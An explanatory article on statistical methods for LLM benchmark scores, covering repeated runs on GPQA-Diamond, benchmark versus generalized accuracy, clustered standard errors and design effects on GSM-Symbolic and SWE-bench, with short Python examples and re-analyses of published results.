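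## GPQA-Diamond: a fixed set of questions, repeated runs and two kinds of accuracy

GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry. It has 198 graduate-level questions, which experts in each field wrote and checked, according to *The Metanym Game* (2026). Every question has four options, so the random baseline is 25%. EvalScope, an evaluation package, lists average scores of about 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts.

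A guesser gets 49.5 of the 198 questions right on average, and 61 right (30.8%) is the lowest score that beats chance at the 0.05 level. Leading models score far above that, up to 94.2% on Mercor's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, but some small models do not. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B with standard software, and it got 49 right.

Because the exam is short, testers often run it several times. More runs give a steadier score, but they don't add any questions.

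### Two kinds of accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report analyzes 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, Global-MMLU Lite and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. It estimates accuracy on the fixed questions (benchmark accuracy) separately from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy).

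Suppose a model gives the same answers every time and gets 124 of the 198 questions right, or 62.6%. One run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly, so the correct confidence interval has zero width. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because it might have scored higher or lower on a different set of 198 questions. The standard error of that estimate is 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 69%.

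Both intervals come from the same answers. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Sometimes only the fixed questions matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, where the candidate only has to know the listed answers. But most people who quote a GPQA-Diamond score mean that the model is good at graduate-level science, which is a claim about generalized accuracy.

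A claim that a model beats chance usually needs generalized accuracy too. A guesser that picks one option at random for each question and keeps those picks on every run might get 54 of the 198 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy would then be 27.3%, which is above 25%, and every rerun would give the same score. But it would still average 25% on new questions, because it is only guessing.

### Splitting the variance

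The two standard errors differ because a score varies for two reasons. Some questions are easier for the model than others, so the score depends on which questions are in the test. The model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gets question *i* right, and let *μ* be the average of these probabilities. The variance of a single result is then

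*μ*(1 − *μ*) = variance of the *p*ᵢ + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The first term on the right is the between-question variance, and the second is the within-question variance.

For example, suppose a model always gets half the questions right, never gets a quarter of them right, and gets the remaining quarter right half the time. Its expected score is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Only the last group of questions contributes to the within-question variance, which is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. The between-question variance is

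0.5 × (1 − 0.625)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.625)² + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.625)² = 0.1719

The two add up to 0.2344, which equals 0.625 × 0.375.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the effect of repeated runs. With *n* questions and *K* runs,

SE² for generalized accuracy = between/*n* + within/(*nK*)

SE² for benchmark accuracy = within/(*nK*)

| Runs of the 198 questions | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
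|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 2 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 0.6 points |
| No limit | 2.9 points | 0 |

After ten runs, the 95% interval for benchmark accuracy is 61.4% to 63.6%, while the interval for generalized accuracy is still 56.6% to 68.4%. Extra runs reduce only the within-question variance, which here is about a quarter of the single-run total. They help more when the model's answers to many questions vary between runs. In Miller's example, where the *p*ᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds.

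A single run can't separate the two parts, because it gives only one result per question. With two or more runs, a few lines of Python give both standard errors. Here `scores` has one row per question and one column per run, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

```
import numpy as np
n, K = scores.shape
question_means = scores.mean(axis=1)
se_generalized = question_means.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)
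se_benchmark = np.sqrt(scores.var(axis=1, ddof=1).mean() / (n * K))
```

Published error bars don't always make clear which kind of accuracy they describe. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes Anthropic's label on some benchmark results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." If this means resampling the attempts at each problem while keeping the set of problems fixed, the bars describe benchmark accuracy and are too narrow for a claim about general ability.

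Using the wrong standard error can also make a test miss real differences. Epoch AI, a research group, ran GPQA-Diamond on eight models and compared its results with the developers' published scores. For Llama 4 Maverick, the published score was 69.8%, and Epoch got 67.0% with a standard error of 2.8 points. It found no significant difference for any of the eight models. But a standard error of that size includes the variation from drawing different questions, and both sides used the same 198. The comparison should use the standard error for benchmark accuracy, which is smaller. None of the gaps was larger than 2.8 points, so the published scores still look broadly accurate, but the test could easily have missed a modest exaggeration.

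### Ten runs of 198 questions are not 1,980 questions

Pape and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, on GPQA-Diamond twelve times using Ollama. It scored 27.27%, or 54 of 198 questions, every time. A single run has a p-value of 0.25 against guessing. Pooling the twelve runs as 648 right out of 2,376 would lower the p-value to 0.006, even though the eleven extra runs added no information.

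The binomial test assumes that each answer is an independent guess. This holds if a guesser makes new guesses in every run, but not if it repeats its choices from earlier runs.

| Guesser | Between-question variance | Within-question variance | Standard error over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses afresh every time | 0 | 0.1875 | 1.0 point |
| Repeats its first choice | 0.1875 | 0 | 3.1 points |

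These two guessers are indistinguishable in a single run. Over ten runs, the pooled test uses the 1.0-point standard error for both, so a guesser that repeats its choices would pass at the 0.05 level about 31% of the time.

Language models tend to give the same answer when a question is repeated, especially at low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero, the setting Pape and colleagues used, the model always takes the most probable one. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models at temperature zero on thousands of reworded school mathematics problems, and only 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed between right and wrong. The wording of the solutions changed more often.

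Lowering the temperature does not make a score more precise as an estimate of ability. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test on which its probabilities of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the within-question variance disappears but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Within-question noise was smaller at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.8, but between-question noise was larger, and the total stayed about the same.

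Shuffling the answer options before each run solves part of the problem. If a model always answers C, its ten runs then amount to 1,980 independent guesses. But a model may instead pick the option that sounds most technical, wherever it appears, and its runs will then not be independent.

Repeated runs can be tested against chance in two simple ways. The tester can choose one run in advance and apply the exact binomial test to its 198 answers, which is valid for both kinds of guesser but ignores the other runs. Or the tester can average each question's results over the runs, compute the standard error for generalized accuracy as in the code above, and check whether the score is far enough above 25%. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a gap of about 1.64 standard errors. For DeepSeek R1 Distill, the standard error is 3.2 points and the score is 2.3 points above chance, a gap of 0.7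 standard errors. This second method relies on the normal approximation, which is reasonably accurate with 198 questions and a 25% baseline.

By the same calculation, ten runs of the model with an expected score of 62.5% give as precise an estimate of generalized accuracy as one run on about 261 questions.

Pipette's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard runs each question five times and publishes the percentage of all 990 attempts that were correct. This pooled percentage is a good estimate of the score, but using 990 as the sample size in the standard error formula would be a mistake. At a score of 62.5%, it would give a standard error of 1.5 points, when the correct figure for generalized accuracy could easily be about 3.

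Repeated runs also allow stricter scoring, which needs its own random baselines. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each GPQA-Diamond question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times. When they counted a question only if all 100 answers were right, the models did no better than random guessing. That comparison uses a baseline of 25%, which assumes a guesser that picks one answer per question and repeats it every time. A guesser that chose afresh each time would almost never get all 100 right, so its baseline would be practically zero, and any score much above that would be evidence of knowledge. Because the models were run at temperature zero, the guesser that repeats its answer is the closer match, and 25% is a sensible if demanding standard.

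### What mixed models add

The methods so far use only averages and variances. NIST also recommends a generalized linear mixed model, which describes how each result comes about. In its simplest form, the model gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and the probability *p* of a right answer depends on the difference between them:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability − difficulty

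The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when *p* is 50%, positive above that and negative below. A system with an ability of 2 gets a question of difficulty 0 right 88% of the time, a question of difficulty 2 half the time, and a question of difficulty 4 12% of the time. "Mixed" means that the model estimates some quantities individually, such as the abilities, and treats others, here the difficulties, as random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. Treating difficulties this way suits generalized accuracy because new questions would be further draws from the same distribution.

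Generalized accuracy is the probability of a right answer averaged over the distribution of question difficulties. It can differ a good deal from the probability on a question of average difficulty. If the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the system with an ability of 2 has a generalized accuracy of about 78%, compared with an 88% probability of answering a question of average difficulty correctly.

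On GPQA-Diamond, NIST's mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging over repeated runs, but with narrower intervals. Both methods used the same data, so the extra precision depends on the models' added assumptions. One is that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which would fit the 62.5% example badly because its questions fall into three separate groups. Another, in the simple form above, is that the probability of a right answer can drop to zero on a hard enough question, whereas a guesser still has a 25% chance on four options. NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and that the intervals are more efficient when the model is "well specified". Simple averaging seems safer for a score close to chance.

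NIST found that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions, so either models and people find different questions hard or the labels were poor.

Splitting variance into between-question and within-question parts can also distinguish two tasks with the same average score. In BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" asks word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. The models answered each penguin question more consistently than each fallacies question, but the penguin questions differed more in difficulty, with some much harder than others.

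This affects whether a tester should add questions or runs. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model scores 83% on two 100-question tasks. On the first, it gets the same 83 questions right every time and the rest wrong. On the second, it has an 83% chance of getting each question right. After one run, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 3.8 points on both tasks. After ten runs, it is still 3.8 points on the first task but 1.2 on the second. A task like the penguin one therefore needs more questions, while more runs are enough for a task like the fallacies one.

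Mixed models can also test against chance. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) did this with a baseline of 50%, or log-odds of 0. Bard's estimated log-odds were −0.688, significantly below chance, Mixtral's were 0.103, consistent with guessing, and Llama 2's were 0.752, significantly above chance. With four options, chance is 25%, or log-odds of −1.10, so the software's default comparison with 0 would test whether the model beats 50%. The estimate also applies to a question of average difficulty, so when difficulty varies widely, it is better to calculate average accuracy and compare that with 25%.

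Analysts can add further terms for anything else that varies. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, used resampling to measure three sources of variation in four models' scores on reading questions in several languages. The typical standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.8 points between runs, 0.6 to 1.2 points between resampled question sets and 5 to 12 points between languages. Supporting a claim that a model can answer questions "in any language" therefore requires a sample of languages, and more questions in the same few languages would hardly help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Adding tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks, but not the error from the scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools.

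### What an ordinary interval leaves out

An ordinary confidence interval from one run, such as Wilson's, uses the total variance, so it accounts for variation both in which questions are drawn and in how the model answers the same questions. It doesn't account for changes in anything else, such as the prompt, software or hardware.

Zhang and colleagues measured variation between runs by collecting 50 answers to every question from four models on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 7B's best run scored 2.3 points higher than its worst, which is about what the within-question variance predicts for 50 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 18.6 points, but the same calculation predicts about 3. Something probably affected whole runs, which formulas that treat answers as independent don't account for.

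Ordinary variation between runs can change the order of similar models. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran four models of similar size 50 times. On GPQA-Diamond, a single run reversed the order of two models' average scores between 10% and 42% of the time, depending on the pair.

Meincke and colleagues found that starting a question with "Please" instead of "I order you to" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual GPQA-Diamond questions by up to 60 points. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even as the most extreme among 198 questions, because with 100 answers per wording the standard error of the difference is at most 7 points. The changes went in both directions and largely canceled out over the whole benchmark.

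Other changes to the prompt don't cancel out. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks, including GPQA, without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or extra spaces or by paraphrasing. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 points and those of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. These averages use the worst change of that type on each benchmark, so a typical change lowers scores less. They also split the variance as above, with reworded prompts in place of repeated runs, and found that up to half of it came from differences between versions of the same question. They call this an upper limit because they ran each version only once and so could not separate the effect of the wording from ordinary randomness.

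Pape and colleagues ran the same models with the same settings on six software programs. DeepSeek R1 Distill's score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 27.27% to 35.86%. The p-value against guessing is 0.25 for the lowest score and about 0.0004 for the highest, so the choice of program determines whether the model scores significantly better than guessing. On each program, the score was identical in all twelve runs, so repeated runs on a single program would not have revealed this variation.

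Some of the differences came from hidden defaults. Ollama added a special marker at the start of each prompt, and removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's GPQA-Diamond score by 4.55 points. Ollama also penalized repeated words. Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults, because programs round numbers and order their calculations differently.

Pape and colleagues repeated their comparison on another type of graphics chip. The largest gap between programs was 17.2 points on that chip and 16.6 on the original, which suggests that the software matters more than the chip.

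Many testers send their questions to a company that hosts the model, so they never see the software or chip it runs on. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, cites a 2025 comparison in which Amazon's service scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA-Diamond than the leading host of the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, over 16 runs. The gap later narrowed. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool use, compared with 37% for its own copy of the model. Some hosts of another model, GLM-5.2, cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning. The prompt may also differ between runs on different dates, since *Dating the Model* (2026) found that some systems insert the current date into it without telling the user.

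Repeated runs on the same set-up don't reveal differences between the programs used to run a benchmark. Pape and colleagues advise testers to report those differences separately from variation between runs and, where possible, to run each benchmark on both a reference program and a fast one and publish the gap. This matters most for scores near the baseline, where a difference of a few points can determine whether a model beats chance.

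## GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench Verified: questions that share a source

Asking a model the same question again adds little information, and changing only the numbers often adds little more. The 5,000 school mathematics problems in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from Apple, come from only 100 problems in GSM8K. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned each original into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in every template 50 times. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an AI system must fix reported problems in real software, all drawn from 12 Python repositories (a repository holds the code of one project).

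A model that can't solve one version of a problem will probably fail most of the other 49, so its 5,000 answers carry much less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated questions. The standard errors in the earlier examples assume that questions are independent, so they are usually too small when questions share a template, a passage or a repository.

### The design effect

Let *m* be the number of questions from each source, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the results on two questions from the same source. If *ρ* is 0, the questions are effectively independent. If it is 1, the model gets all the questions from a source right or all of them wrong. Leslie Kish gave the standard formula in 1965, for surveys that interview several people in each neighborhood:

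design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a score. The variance of a total includes a term for every pair of correlated results, so each question adds its own variance once, plus a share *ρ* of that variance for each of the *m* − 1 other questions from its source.

Suppose a model scores 60% on 100 questions about 20 passages, with five questions per passage and a correlation of *ρ* = 0.3 between results on questions that share a passage. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error is 4.9 points if the questions are treated as independent, and 4.9 × √2.2 = 7.3 points after correcting for the shared passages. The test is as precise as one with 100/2.2 ≈ 45 independent questions.

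Even a weak correlation matters when many questions share a source. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of safety tests with prompts written from templates, where *ρ* = 0.1 produces a design effect of 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that averages 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median *ρ* for the difference between two models was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. For two pairs of models it was 6.7 and 31.5, because most of each pair's gap came from a few subjects.

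Ignoring clustering can also make one model's lead over another look better supported than it is. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with 5,180 questions that come from fewer than 120 rules. For the difference between the top two models, a test that treats the questions as independent gives p = 0.15, while a test on the average score for each rule gives p = 0.51. The paper reports a within-rule correlation (*ρ*) of 0.896, which leaves the equivalent of only about 130 independent questions. That number looks too low, because with so high a correlation a model would answer all the questions from most rules correctly or all of them incorrectly, and this happened for only 7.3% of rule-model pairs. The paper's rule-level intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10 and roughly 500 independent questions.

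### The clustered standard error

An analyst who has the individual results doesn't need to know *ρ*. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists already use:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the result on question *i*, *s̄* is the overall score, and the sum covers every pair of different questions from the same source, with each pair counted in both orders. If answers to questions from the same source tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

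A shortcut gives almost the same answer. It takes the number of right answers for each source minus the number expected at the overall score, squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by *n*. Suppose a model answers five questions on each of four passages and gets 5, 4, 2 and 1 right, for an overall score of 12 out of 20, or 60%. The expected number is 3 per passage, so the differences are 2, 1, −1 and −2. Their squares add up to 10, which gives a standard error of √10/20 = 0.158, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.110.

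In Python, `scores` holds a 1 or 0 for each question and `source` holds the number of its source, starting from 0:

```
import numpy as np
diff = np.bincount(source, weights=scores - scores.mean())
se = np.sqrt((diff**2).sum()) / len(scores)
```

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

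| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

In its summary of the result, Anthropic says that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the ordinary ones, and warns that researchers who ignore clustering may find differences between models that don't exist. On DROP, the ratio is 3.05, which gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Miller concludes that the published intervals for Llama 3 on reading comprehension are probably too narrow.

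### A hundred problems from ten templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing small tests from a pool of results. The pool held 20 problems from each of 250 GSM-Symbolic templates, including two harder sets that also derive from the 100 original questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered every problem 64 times. Qiu drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems under each of four sampling plans, used 16 answers per problem, and compared each test's score with the score on the whole pool.

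| Plan | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 points | 0.99 |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.88 points | 0.92 |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.62 points | 0.69 |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.24 points | 0.51 |

Every row has the same number of problems, number of answers and mix of difficulty. The ordinary interval also extends about 6.8 points on each side of the score in every row. That distance is 2.6 standard deviations in the first row but only 0.7 in the last, where the interval misses the pool's score about half the time. Two equally good models tested on different sets of ten templates could easily have scores 10 points apart.

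The choice of template accounts for about three quarters of the variance between problems (*ρ* = 0.74), so extra problems from the same template add little precision. Going from five problems per template to ten reduces the score's standard deviation by only about 2%. A tester who wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points with 100 problems needs at least 50 templates.

### Forty tasks from two repositories

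The effect is weaker on SWE-bench Verified. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems that had solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks. For a typical system, differences between repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variance, and much of that came from differences in task difficulty. Scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points on 40 random tasks and 9.0 points on 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so the second plan is about as precise as 26 random tasks. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the ordinary 95% interval had 83% coverage.

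Choosing repositories at random also introduced a bias that no standard error formula corrects. Scores came out 3 to 4 points too low on average because each repository had the same chance of selection, however many tasks it contributed to the benchmark.

### Predicting the error from earlier results

Qiu mainly asked whether a tester can predict the loss of precision before running the test. On GSM-Symbolic, he estimated *ρ* from a pilot with 15 of the original questions and checked the prediction on the other 85. On SWE-bench, he used ten randomly chosen systems to predict the results for the other 119.

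The design effect formula was only a rough guide, because it assumes an endless supply of sources. If a test uses 40 of 85 available templates, its score varies less from one draw to the next than the formula implies, and if it used all 85, the choice of templates would add no variation at all. For a test with *t* of *T* sources and *v* of the *N* problems from each, the variance of the score is

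(1 − *t*/*T*) × *B*/*t* + (1 − *v*/*N*) × *W*/(*tv*) + *A*/(*tv*)

where *B* is the variance between sources, *W* is the variance between problems from the same source, and *A* is the variance between repeated answers. Qiu's version also combines groups of different difficulty. The table shows how many times larger the standard deviation is than in the most spread-out plan, which is 100 templates for GSM-Symbolic and 40 random tasks for SWE-bench.

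| Plan | Design effect formula | Full formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench, 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

These figures are medians. On GSM-Symbolic, the error in predictions from a single pilot ranged from −13% to +16%. The SWE-bench prediction is for a typical system, and *ρ* varied about tenfold between systems. Predictions of the median based on three earlier systems were nearly as accurate as those based on ten.

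After the test, the tester can widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using the pilot's estimate of *ρ*. For ten templates with ten problems each, the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. This raised coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 on GSM-Symbolic and to 0.94 or 0.95 on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 answers, more than the 1,600 needed for one test, so a pilot is worth running only if the tester will reuse the estimate. For SWE-bench, the earlier results were already available.

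The correction failed for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts is right. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. Qiu suggests that either the pilot was too small to estimate *ρ* for this measure, since the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.61, or the simple formula leaves out something that matters more for pass@16. The correction looked slightly better in Qiu's first analysis, where the pilot and the check used different versions of the same original questions. The overlap may not fully explain the difference, because the first pilot also covered about 35 original questions instead of 15. Qiu still advises testers to use different original questions for the pilot and the test.

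A good prediction also doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variation. The 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 have no templates, so Qiu grouped them by subject and difficulty. When each test took all its problems from 12 of the 35 groups, the formula predicted the extra variation fairly well (3.14 times, against 2.87 measured). But when every test had the same mix of subjects and levels, the ordinary interval needed no correction. Likewise, if a new edition of MMLU-Pro would have the same 14 subjects, the subjects aren't a random sample of sources, and a design effect of 31.5 exaggerates the uncertainty.

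### Too few sources

Without outside data, the tester has to estimate the variation between sources from the test itself. The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both do this. The bootstrap resamples whole sources with replacement instead of single questions. Both methods work well only with many sources.

With one source, the clustered standard error and the bootstrap both fail. The source is the whole test, so its number of right answers equals the number expected at the overall score, and the clustered standard error is zero. Every bootstrap resample is also the same. With two sources of equal size, the bootstrap can only draw the first twice, the second twice, or one of each. Its 95% interval therefore runs from one source's score to the other's, and it contains the true rate only if one score is above that rate and the other below, which happens about half the time.

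On SWE-bench, Qiu found that the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell from 0.91 with eight repositories to 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. On GSM-Symbolic, coverage was 0.97 with 50 templates, 0.93 with 20 and 0.85 with ten.

If there are at least five or so sources, a better formula helps. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* tests a Wilson interval in which *n* is divided by the design effect and then multiplied by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* is the 97.5% point of the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of sources. The multiplication allows for error in estimating the variation between sources. For a score of 60% on 100 questions from ten sources, with *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and *t* is 2.26, so *n* falls from 100 to 27 and then to 20. The Wilson interval widens from 50%–69% to 39%–78%.

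The paper simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, with about 3 or 30 texts from each, and a classifier that was right 90% of the time. The adjusted Wilson interval had coverage of about 0.95 throughout, but the Wald interval's coverage was too low even after adjustment. With 20 people and 30 texts each, a cluster bootstrap reached only 0.917, even with an extra small-sample correction. The simulated *ρ* was about 0.1, so the results may not hold for templates with a *ρ* of 0.74.

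Bowyer and colleagues simulated stronger clustering in tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew an overall accuracy for each test, then an accuracy for each cluster that varied around it, with a random number *d* controlling how much the clusters differed. In their model *ρ* equals 1/(1 + *d*), and *ρ* was above 0.59 in half of the tests. On small tests, neither the ordinary normal interval nor the clustered one had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian interval that allowed for clusters was accurate at every size.

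That interval comes from a hierarchical model, which estimates the overall accuracy and the differences between clusters together. The analyst draws thousands of possible pairs of overall accuracy and *d* from the prior and weights each pair by the probability of the observed number of right answers in each cluster, given that pair. The analyst then redraws the accuracies according to these weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls the idea behind such models partial pooling, a compromise between treating all questions as equally hard and treating each one separately.

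As in the simulation of independent questions, the data came from the prior that the method assumes, which favors the method. With other distributions, its coverage was still generally no worse than that of the normal interval. But one or two sources provide almost no information about how much sources differ, so the width of the interval then depends mainly on the prior. In that case, an analyst should base the prior on results from other sources, as Qiu did with *ρ*, or add sources to the test.

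### Clustering and the test against chance

Guessing almost never produces a correct answer on GSM-Symbolic or SWE-bench, but many multiple-choice tests also contain related questions. This clustering does not affect the exact binomial test if the system guesses independently on each question, or if it always picks the same position and the tester shuffles the options separately for each question. In both cases, the system's results are independent even when the questions are related.

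Treating questions as independent is not safe if the system responds to a superficial feature that all questions from a template share. Suppose a test has ten templates with ten four-option questions each, and the system always picks the most technical-sounding option. If that option is right for either all or none of a template's questions, the system has a one in four chance of getting the whole template right. It gets at least four templates right 22% of the time, which means at least 40 right answers out of 100, when 33 are normally enough for significance.

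The tester can avoid this false positive by counting templates instead of questions. The system would then need to get six of the ten templates right (p = 0.020), because five gives p = 0.078. If the system gets only some of the questions within a template right, the tester can use a one-sided t-test to compare the templates' average scores with 25%.

### Which claims about GSM-Symbolic hold up

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and concluded that language models don't reason formally. They pointed out that scores varied between versions of the same problems, that most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and that adding an irrelevant statement to a problem sharply lowered scores. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR 2025) tested these claims with standard statistics.

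Mirzadeh and colleagues built 50 sets of 100 problems, with one problem from each template in every set. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 74% on the original problems and between about 69% and 81% on the new sets. Chance alone can explain this range, since the Wilson interval for 74 right out of 100 is 65% to 82%. Sampling variance is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which grows as accuracy falls toward 50%, so scores vary more on harder problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues also saw this larger variation as a sign of weak reasoning.

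The new sets varied less than sets of independent problems would. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports a later rerun in which Gemma 2 9B averaged 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between sets, compared with the 4.9 that independent problems would give. All 50 sets use the same 100 templates, so the spread between them leaves out the variation from choosing templates and is too small to serve as the error of a claim about school mathematics in general.

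The evidence that models score lower on new versions of the questions is weaker than it first appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that the original score was often more than one standard deviation from the average of the new sets, but for any one model a gap that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. The ICLR re-analysis used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. It also tested the overall trend on seven models from different families, to avoid counting closely related models separately. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest.

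Two of those four significant differences may come from errors in the data. Długosz and colleagues list the published scores next to those from their rerun. Gemma 7B, which seemed to do worse on the new versions, and Llama 3 8B, which seemed to do better, each have the same published average as their instruction-tuned versions. In the rerun, Gemma 7B scored almost the same on both sets of problems and Llama 3 8B did worse on the new ones, so the published table probably repeats two figures by mistake.

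The re-analysis had only total scores, so it could not match each new problem to its original. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and fitted a mixed model with a separate difficulty for each template, resampling whole templates to get p-values. Eight models did significantly worse on the new versions. After Holm's correction, the drop was significant for only one, Microsoft's phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. The other models may also have been affected, since all but one of the 20 scored lower on the new versions and 100 templates are too few to detect a drop of a few points reliably.

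Larger numbers in the new problems may explain part of the drop. One template used totals of 100 to 500 where the original problem had 62. The ICLR re-analysis estimates that this alone would cut the rate at which Phi-3.5-mini gets all the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. When they controlled for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

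Every model did significantly worse when irrelevant statements were added, but the reason is less clear. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so the study used Claude to write new irrelevant statements for 945 problems, and the large drop reappeared. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the statements were truly irrelevant. Others could reasonably change the answer, such as a remark that some baskets in a basketball game were later reclassified as two-pointers. On the 117 clean problems, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero using intervals that resampled whole templates. The new statements may have been easier to ignore than Apple's, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a small effect, but the results do rule out a drop as large as GPT-4o's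 original one, from 94.9% to 63.0%.

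## Arithmetic in GPT-3 models: when a score looks no better than chance

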